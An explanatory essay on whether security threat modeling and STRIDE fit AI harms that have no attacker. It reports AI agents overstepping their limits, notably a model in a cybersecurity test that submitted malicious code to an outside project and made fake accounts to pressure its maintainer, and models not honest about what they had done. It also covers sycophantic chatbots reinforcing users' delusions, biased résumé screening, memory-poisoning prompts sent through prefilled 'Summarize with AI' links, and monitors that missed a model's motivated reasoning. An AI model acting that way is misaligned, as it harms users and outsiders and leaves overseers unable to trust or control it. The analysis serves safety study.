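# Security threat modeling and AI failures of values and ethics

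## Threat modeling in security and the harms it is asked to cover

Threat modeling is a planning exercise from computer security. The people who build a system describe how it works, list what could go wrong and who could cause it, and decide what to do about each threat, ideally before they have written much code. The structured account they produce is called a threat model. Microsoft began to promote the technique across its products around 1999. Universities still teach Microsoft's version, for example in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a course chapter now in its fifth revision.

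Developers have started to use threat modeling on AI systems, and they want it to cover more kinds of harm. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance lists risks that older threat models often overlook, including reinforcement of bias, overreliance on wrong answers, and harm from persuasive but mistaken responses. All of these can happen in ordinary use, without an attacker. Threat modeling was developed to deal with intruders, and it isn't obvious how much of it works for these other harms.

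Security practitioners disagree on whether the definition of threat modeling should include an attacker. *Threat modeling*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a way to assess risk by representing both "the attack and defense sides" of a system or a piece of data. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, doesn't mention an attacker in its definition, which is analyzing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. The Manifesto also warns against focusing too much on adversaries. A harm that involves no attack is outside the scope of NIST's definition. It could fall within the Manifesto's if it counts as a security or privacy concern, but a biased hiring tool doesn't clearly count as either.

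### Four questions

Security consultant Adam Shostack's *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) organizes threat modeling around four questions, whose wording he refined between 2006 and 2014.

Shostack starts with the question "What are we working on?" The usual answer is a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for Microsoft developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack, shows the standard symbols. Circles stand for processes (running programs), parallel lines for data stores such as files and databases, arrows for data in motion, and rectangles for the people and outside systems that supply or consume the data. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, where data or commands pass between parts that the builders trust to different degrees. In the article's example, salespeople at a fictional company, Fabrikam, send accounting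 files from their laptops across a trust boundary to a central server. The server's designers should assume very little about what arrives, because an attacker need not use Fabrikam's software or follow its protocols.

The team next asks, "What can go wrong?" It lists its assets, which are the things the analysis sets out to protect, such as data, money, safety or trust. It also lists adversaries, which are agents with a goal and some capabilities who try to make the system do what its owner does not want. Microsoft's 2026 guidance suggests working out who the adversary is, what they are trying to achieve, and how the system could help them, intentionally or not. The team then goes through the diagram and writes down the threats to each part, looking for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an adversary can exploit to break a security property, such as the secrecy of a file.

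Hernan and colleagues point out that engineers might reasonably ignore a fault with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at random. But an attacker can set up exactly the conditions that trigger it, so the odds of an accident are a poor guide to the risk.

A systematic search also finds threats that brainstorming misses. In the Fabrikam example, a stock question about replayed messages leads to one that nobody had thought of. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same valid sales file twice. The file is authentic and the salesperson is allowed to send it, but only once.

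A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. Elimination often means dropping a feature. In Shostack's example, a signup process collects pictures of identity documents, and a team may conclude that securing pictures it will never use again isn't worth the trouble.

The last question is "Did we do a good job?", which the Manifesto relaxes to "a good enough job". Hernan and colleagues concede that there are no well-established measures of a threat model's quality. They add that nobody can yet show that an assembled system resists a given threat, even if every component does so alone.

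Shostack deliberately kept the wording of his questions loose so that people would name problems instead of arguing about what counts as a threat, and he notes that the same questions work for crossing a busy street. Questions this general give little help with where to look, so most teams use a checklist to answer the second one, "What can go wrong?"

### STRIDE

The best-known checklist is STRIDE, an acronym of six threat types. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it in *The threats to our products*, an article dated April 1, 1999, in an internal Microsoft journal. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, outsiders could not read the article for over a decade. Hernan and colleagues paired each threat type with a security property, as shown below.

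| Threat type | What happens | Security property it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or system, for instance with a web page that imitates a login screen | Authentication: the system has established who its users are |
| Tampering | Someone changes data they should not be able to change, in storage or in transit | Integrity: only appropriate people change data, and only in appropriate ways |
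| Repudiation | Someone acts and can later deny it, because no record proves otherwise | Non-repudiation: users cannot perform an action and then deny it |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches people who should not see it | Confidentiality: only the intended people can get at data |
| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable or unusable | Availability: the system is ready when people need it |
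| Elevation of privilege | A user gains more rights than they should have | Authorization: the system explicitly allows or denies each user access |

An analyst can go through the diagram symbol by symbol, checking each one against the threats on the checklist that apply to it. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. People and outside systems are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six threats. Each category also has known remedies, so naming a threat helps the team fix it.

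STRIDE is a loose classification. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, a post for developers, cautions that the categories overlap heavily, since an attacker who gains extra privileges may well use them to tamper with data. Hernan and colleagues find the same overlap in their own example and tell readers not to worry about the terminology. The overlap does no harm when the aim is to find problems, though it would matter more to anyone who wanted to count them.

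The 1999 article gives more attention to non-malicious threats than its reputation suggests. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources, and reserve "attack" for the act of a malicious intruder. Their examples of tampering include data corrupted by faulty code, and under repudiation they list a user who inadvertently deletes sensitive files. NIST's glossary definition of *threat source* also covers situations that "may accidentally trigger a vulnerability".

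These definitions restrict the kind of damage that counts. Kohnfelder and Garg have in mind damage to files, registry keys and data sent over a network. In NIST's definition of a threat, the harm must come through unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. An accident can therefore qualify as a threat, but a harm that involves none of these is not covered, whether or not there is a culprit.

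After the six STRIDE categories, Kohnfelder and Garg listed further problems that software alone could not fully address. One is "trust abuse", in which a product from a trusted source, Microsoft included, violates the user's privacy requirements "intentionally or unintentionally". In a 2022 interview with the publisher No Starch Press, Kohnfelder said that STRIDE "never purported to cover the only threats" that software faces. He named robots and self-driving cars as systems that bring new forms of harm.

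### An attack on a chatbot's memory

Threat modeling works well on the security problems it was designed for, even when the system is an AI. Many chatbots now keep a memory store of facts and preferences that carries over between conversations. In February, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to get their own sites saved there as trusted sources. A website's "Summarize with AI" button opens the visitor's own chatbot with a prompt already filled in, which asks it to summarize the page and to remember the site as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, the researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All 31 were real businesses, and free tools had made the technique about as easy as installing a plugin.

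The terms of threat modeling fit this case well. On the diagram, the user and the website are external entities, the chatbot is a process, and the memory is a data store. A trust boundary separates what the user writes from what the website supplies, and the prefilled link carries the website's text across it. The asset is the integrity of the memory, on which the neutrality of the chatbot's later advice depends. The adversary is a company that wants more recommendations and needs only a hyperlink to pursue them. In STRIDE's terms, this is tampering with a data store. It is also spoofing, because the chatbot treats the planted entry as the user's own preference. If nothing records where the entry came from, repudiation is a threat as well.

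In June, Microsoft (2026) described protections in its Copilot assistant that follow from this analysis. Classifiers inspect content for malicious instructions and strip them out before anything enters the memory. Another check compares each explicit memory write with what the user was trying to do. An audit log records every update so a security team can investigate afterward. Under the company's design principles, each memory should also carry data about its origin, deterministic software rather than instructions to the model should control access to the store, and users should be able to review and delete what the chatbot has saved.

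It is harder to say whether all this amounts to a good job. The February researchers counted attempts rather than successes, and they report that the prompts' effectiveness varied between chatbots and over time. Their evidence shows that the threat is real and easy to carry out, but not how many people got worse advice.

The planted sentence itself is harmless. If the user had typed "remember this site as a trusted source", the same entry in the same store would be a legitimate preference. Whether it counts as a violation depends on who wrote it and whether the user agreed, and a security engineer knows how to check both.

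### When nobody attacks

The chatbot can still harm the user when there is no attacker, the user chose to save every memory, and every message comes from the person it appears to come from. Harm without an attacker is harm from ordinary use of a system when nobody involved is trying to cause it.

Such harm can arise in at least two ways, which often overlap. In a value failure, the system pursues or rewards something other than what its developers or users would want on reflection. For example, a chatbot might learn to win its users' approval when they would rather have the truth. In an ethics failure, the system wrongs people, even if it behaves exactly as specified. A lender's model might predict defaults accurately, as its designers asked, and still treat some applicants unjustly.

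The security term "vulnerability" fits these cases badly, and some researchers who design reporting schemes for AI problems have proposed the broader term "flaw". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behavior outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, so nobody has to be able to exploit it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses the word more broadly, for conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malicious intent. Its glossary defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguishes them only by who uses them: safety engineers use the first and security professionals the second. But the terms also differ in meaning,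 because a vulnerability in the usual security sense, unlike a hazard, implies someone who could exploit it.

Two cases will serve as tests.

The first is a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user grows more confident in a false belief as the chatbot affirms it. Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, retell his case and trace such episodes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562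 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Because the researchers sought out people who had come to harm, this figure doesn't show how common delusional spirals are.

In the second case, an employer uses a language model to screen résumés, and the model slightly disfavors one group. This is group bias, which means treating one group worse than others, and it is often visible only across many outputs. Nobody at the employer or the developer wants it, and they may be unable to guess which group it hurts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models with paired résumés and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that gaps between equally qualified candidates also depend on the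 model, the job, and whether the model is allowed to decline to choose.

For the poisoned memory, an analyst can name the adversary, the property the attack violated and the asset it harmed. The analyst can also find the attack in a log, rate its severity and fix the vulnerability. How many of these steps are possible for Torres's chatbot or for the screener?

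## The adversary when nobody intends the harm

An analyst of the memory attack knows what the adversary wants, so they can start with anything that makes the chatbot favor a particular site and leave most other things for later. They can also leave out the model's weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine its behavior), because a company that can only plant text in a link can't change them. And the team knows it can stop strengthening a defense once planted text no longer reaches the memory, or once getting it there costs the company more than the extra recommendations are worth.

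None of this is available when there is no adversary. An analyst of Torres's chatbot can still ask what might go wrong in a conversation, but the possibilities are countless, and there is no attacker's goal to help decide which to check first. The analyst can't narrow them by capability either, since every user, in any state of mind, is allowed to type. It is also unclear when to stop making the chatbot less agreeable. The team can't aim for zero agreement, because a chatbot that never agreed with anyone would be useless, and there is no attacker's budget to help decide how much agreement is too much.

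Risk is easier to assess when no attacker is trying to cause a failure, because the failure's probability matters again and a team can estimate it from ordinary use. But even a rare failure can still affect many people in a product as large as ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A failure that affects one user in a million each week would affect 500 people a week.

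### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a harm that got through a developer's safety checks without an attacker. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison, in a post of the same name (2025), compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

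The trouble started in training. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

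The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

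As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If only the primary signal counts, the honest answer wins. If the user ratings get 30 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 6.9, so training starts to favor flattery even though nobody has changed the primary signal or decided that flattery is good.

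OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI also says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review, which had four main stages.

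| Review stage | What it checked | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of test questions | Generally good, including on tests of behavior |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model came across as helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
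| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No objection that OpenAI mentions |
| A/B test | How a small group of real users responded, judged by thumbs, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI writes that the safety evaluations that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

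The A/B test was arguably worse than no check, because it looked like independent evidence for the update but largely repeated the measurement that had caused the problem. If people's liking for agreement had distorted the reward, it would also raise the model's score with test users.

Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers saw what was wrong. OpenAI says that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (reprinted in Khaleej Times), reports that one candidate version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left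 it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead for the sake of engagement.

A threat-modeling checklist that included sycophancy might have helped the testers name the problem if they had only a vague unease. If they had already named it and managers overruled them, the checklist would have helped only if it came with the power to block a launch. OpenAI does concede that it had to choose between the testers' subjective warnings and the good test results, and that it chose wrongly.

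The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

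The rollback didn't end the wider problem. The Decoder reports that the restored March version also had sycophancy problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update probably strengthened an existing tendency.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough proxy or a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of each update.

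OpenAI has since done some of this. Its *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, is less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gives poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a further update that October, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, which cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that OpenAI was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for future models. One new test covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the scores don't show how often ordinary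 conversations go wrong.

The promise to let behavior block a launch has had at least one serious test. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to the Wall Street Journal story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI held the model back because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both problems can occur without a malicious user, so the release process had clearly moved beyond the one that approved the April update. But neither is sycophancy, and it is still unclear whether OpenAI would hold back a chatbot that users love because its testers find it too flattering.

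### The user or the developer as the adversary

An analyst who has no attacker could try putting the user in that role, since the user writes the prompts. An April 2026 paper in *Updates on AISI's work*, a publication list from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. A person who wants a chatbot to endorse a theory will rephrase, insist and start again, much as an attacker does to get past a safety filter. A tester can play that person and see how long the chatbot goes without endorsing the theory.

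But in a delusional spiral the user is also the victim. Defenses against an adversary usually deny the adversary something, but Torres needed an honest answer. It's also hard to tell users like him from users who keep objecting because the chatbot is wrong.

If a rival company had flooded ChatGPT with fake thumbs-up votes for flattering answers, that would have counted as tampering under STRIDE, and OpenAI could have looked for the fake accounts and thrown out their votes. Real users may have produced much the same effect by voting honestly, and checking who cast each vote would not have helped with that.

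The developer fits the role of adversary better. Privacy threat modeling already treats the organization that holds personal data as a possible threat, because it can misuse records it is authorized to open. Kohnfelder and Garg's "trust abuse" was an early version of the same idea. A chatbot's developer has a motive, because it earns more when people come back, and the means, because it chooses the reward signals. An analyst who asked what OpenAI would gain from a flattering chatbot would soon identify engagement, and then the A/B test as the stage where an objection was least likely.

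Treating the developer as an adversary is a good way to find conflicts of interest, but it can mislead an analyst who takes it literally. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, and it withdrew its sycophantic update within days. It attributed the problem to a combination of changes that each looked sensible, which an analyst searching for bad intentions could easily miss. The developer also usually writes the threat model and has full control over its own system. It can remove any safeguard it builds, so a defense against it has to come from outside, for example from auditors or the law.

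The résumé screener fits neither role. The applicant doesn't cause the bias, and the employer and the developer gain nothing obvious from it. The reversal that Gao and colleagues found between model generations would also be surprising if someone's steady motive caused the bias.

### The optimization process and the security mindset

A more ambitious proposal is to treat the optimization process, meaning the training that searches for whatever behavior scores well, as the attacker. It draws on an argument about the "security mindset" in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

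In the dialogue, imagining attacks and blocking them is only "ordinary paranoia". The security mindset, as MIRI presents it, also means defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. A paranoid programmer who worries that someone will steal the password file hides it and then encrypts it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a login, so the key is stored somewhere too, and an attacker can steal both. As long as the system can reconstruct a password, somebody may trick it into doing so. The standard solution drops the assumption that the system needs to know the password, and stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that is enough to check a password but not, in practice, to recover it.

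Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies the idea to AI even when there is no outside attacker. A system that is very good at optimizing may find ways of reaching its objective that its designers never thought of, so designing it safely is hard in much the same way as defending against an intelligent attacker. Supporters point out that a program can contain a dozen small weaknesses that cause no trouble in ordinary use until an attacker combines them, and that a powerful enough search could also find such a combination.

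Critics doubt that lessons from security carry over to AI. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, disputes Yudkowsky's view that trained systems are agents that pursue their training objective. Yudkowsky worries that a system trained to predict people's preferences would look for ways to make them easier to predict. Pope replies that such a system makes predictions but doesn't have prediction as a goal. Other critics say that security has a selection bias, because people hear about the systems that break but not the ones that hold. They want a working demonstration before they treat a theoretical weakness as a real one. They also argue that machine learning models tolerate errors that would break ordinary software.

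The security argument, in a modest form, holds up well for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrongly assumed that more thumbs-up votes would mean a better answer, and training exploited the gap between votes and quality. The failure reached the public, which provides the demonstration critics demanded. Pope's point also stands, because training only has to make approved answers more likely, and the model doesn't have to want approval.

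The optimization process also gives the analyst back a starting point for finding failures. For each reward signal, a team can ask what unwanted behavior would score highest. For thumbs-up votes, most people would think of flattery within a minute or two.

But training differs from a human attacker, who looks for a way around each new filter. A chatbot's training can exploit the reward only while it is running, and a filter added afterward is applied to a model with fixed weights. Worst-case thinking is therefore most useful when the developer is choosing the rewards. After release, the probability of failure in ordinary use matters more. The approach also helps little with the résumé screener. Presumably nobody rewarded the model for disfavoring a group. The bias more likely comes from patterns in the data that the reward never corrected, so studying the reward won't reveal which group the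 model disfavors.

### The model as an insider

Some AI systems keep searching after training ends. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and can try one route after another. The case for treating the model itself as the adversary is fairly strong for agents.

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake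 accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI, 2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In security, an insider threat is someone who misuses access that an organization has given them. The comparison works well here because the model had legitimate access and a goal, and it followed a plan of several steps that included deceiving a person. Similar behavior has occurred outside tests. Anthropic describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer after he rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

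The analyst can recover most of what was lost by treating the model as an insider. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which the assigned challenge had no legitimate connection to the outsiders a model might attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six models in 8 percent or fewer. When Mythos 5 gave up, its written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account, and security engineers know how to create obstacles like these. AISI has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, on the principle that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves.

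GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate might differ in a real setting. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real.

The comparison is weaker on motive. A human insider typically wants money or revenge, or works for someone else. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to finish its assigned task, though they call their evidence indirect. They replayed the worst run in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of these edits, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm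 a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model often argued that its target was simulated, and many of its arguments were bad. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported continuing the attack, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". The mistake was more understandable in four other incidents, which Anthropic investigated separately. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

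This affects which insider defenses are worth borrowing. Restricting access works whatever the motive, but looking for signs that the model knows it is doing wrong may not, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning will find an explanation of why the action is acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

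Sycophancy involves no such plan. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o became more agreeable because training had made agreeable answers more likely, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the model was pursuing a further goal. Chandra and colleagues likewise explain delusional spirals using only a tendency to agree. An investigator who treated Torres's chatbot as an insider would search the logs for hidden aims or attempts to gain access, and would find a friendly conversation. A similar search would find nothing suspicious in the résumé screener, which only rates the applications it receives.

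### Searching for harm without an attacker

Researchers can search for failures the way an attacker would without assuming that any attacker exists. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The goal was to find cases in which an ordinary request, with no malicious content anywhere, leads an agent to do something unsafe that the user didn't intend. In the paper's example, a user asks for a new account with limited rights on a server, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole system, which makes every account easier to attack.

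They left out slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, and counted only harm that the agent deliberately worked toward after misreading the request. Where they could, they used the agent's written reasoning to tell the two apart, though they accept that this reasoning is an imperfect guide.

Their system, AutoElicit, starts from harmless tasks in OSWorld, a standard benchmark for these agents. For each task, a language model proposes a plausible harm and a small change to the wording of the request that might make it more likely. Other models score the proposals and discard the weak ones. This produced 361 starting points, or seeds, from 66 tasks. AutoElicit then gives the reworded request to an agent and checks whether the agent did anything harmful. If not, it revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times. Every version has to pass a check that it still reads like a realistic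 request with a safe interpretation.

The table shows how often this led to harm when GPT-5 did the rewording. "System tasks" use the operating system's core tools, and "multi-app tasks" involve several applications.

| Agent | System tasks | Multi-app tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 seeds | 60.8% of 194 seeds |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 seeds | 67.8% of 171 seeds |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 seeds | 86.7% of 60 seeds |

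For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording, so the harm came from the changes in wording. About one Haiku seed in ten led to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical. The evaluator somewhat overreported harm, as three researchers who reviewed a sample of its positive findings confirmed 79.5 percent of them. The wordings also caused harm with other agents. Jones and colleagues tried 117 confirmed examples three times each on seven agents, and between 35 and 54 percent caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. In one common pattern, the agent received a vague request to clean up files and deleted too much.

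These figures don't show how often ordinary users run into trouble, because AutoElicit deliberately searches for the unlucky wording. It gets up to ten tries, and most of its successes came only after it had revised the first version. Although the scenario has no adversary, AutoElicit works like one, with a target harm, a limit on what it may change, and repeated attempts. It is less useful for deciding when a defense is good enough, because a failed search may only mean that ten tries were too few.

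The search also needs a clear definition of harm. Jones and colleagues used one from security, which requires the agent to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. This covers an agent that deletes the wrong files for any reason, but not a chatbot that tells a user his theory is brilliant, because the chatbot's reply doesn't leak data or change any files.

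## Harm made of permitted steps

A security engineer recognizes an attack by the rule it breaks, and each of the six STRIDE categories corresponds to one such rule. If a conversation does serious harm without breaking any of these rules, an analyst who uses only the STRIDE checklist will not record the harm as a threat.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a case to try this on. A man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these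 beliefs. He contacted several politicians, behaved more and more erratically, and was admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

### The conversation checked against STRIDE

Østergaard mentions no break-in, false identity or altered record. Assuming there were none, an analyst would fill in the checklist like this.

| Threat type | Does the conversation break the rule? | Nearest thing to a violation |
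|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | No. The user logs in as himself and reaches the real ChatGPT | Chatbots in such conversations often claim to be conscious |
| Tampering | No. Messages arrive as written, and nobody alters the model or the chat history | The user's beliefs change |
| Repudiation | No. The chat history records who wrote what | None |
| Information disclosure | No. The user chooses what to share, and the answers go only to him | He confides deeply personal matters to a company's product |
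| Denial of service | No. ChatGPT answers whenever he writes | Constant availability makes weeks of intense use possible |
| Elevation of privilege | No. He has an ordinary account, and ChatGPT only produces text | He gives the chatbot's opinion more weight than it deserves |

Spoofing comes closest to fitting, but it doesn't fit. A chatbot that claims to be conscious is passing itself off as something it isn't, and Moore and colleagues found such claims in 21.2 percent of the chatbot messages they studied. But authentication concerns whether the user has reached the system he meant to reach, and he had. Checking for denial of service could work against the user, because a security team wants ChatGPT to answer at any hour, and that may be part of the trouble for someone who is becoming manic.

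Some messages in delusional conversations do break other rules, such as developers' general ban on chatbots encouraging violence, and a filter can look for those. But *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, warns that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people can develop even when no message is overtly unsafe. Single replies can also be hard to classify. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, one tester saw GPT-5 redirect a user and reinforce the user's delusion in the same sentence.

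The résumé screener passes the STRIDE test too, since it only scores the applications it receives.

### How true facts can build a false belief

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether delusional spirals can be blamed on careless users who fail to see through flattery. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, meaning she changes her mind by exactly as much as each new piece of evidence warrants, given what she believes about its source.

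In their example, she is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model's world they are safe. The conversation runs in rounds of four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, which are like two headlines in the day's news. Each fact points toward safety or toward danger.
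3. The chatbot replies with one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

The facts are noisy. Vaccines are safe in this world, so each fact points toward safety with probability 3/5 and toward danger with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, the probabilities would be reversed. The user knows this, but at first she assumes the chatbot is impartial.

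A fact that points toward danger is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so hearing one multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5. Hearing a fact that points toward safety divides those odds by 1.5, so opposing facts cancel and only the difference between the two counts matters. She starts at even odds and needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99 percent sure. Eleven more facts for danger than for safety give odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9 percent, and twelve give about 130 to 1, or just over 99 percent.

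Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes 99 percent sure of the false belief within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they became more common as π rose. At π = 1, they happened in half of all conversations, because the user ended up certain of whichever opinion she had voiced first.

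Invented facts don't fully explain this. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, and it caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every π above zero.

In the most important version for threat modeling, the chatbot may not invent anything and can only choose which of its two true facts to mention. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts point toward safety, which happens 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). So 64 percent of its sycophantic replies support the false belief, compared with 40 percent of impartial ones.

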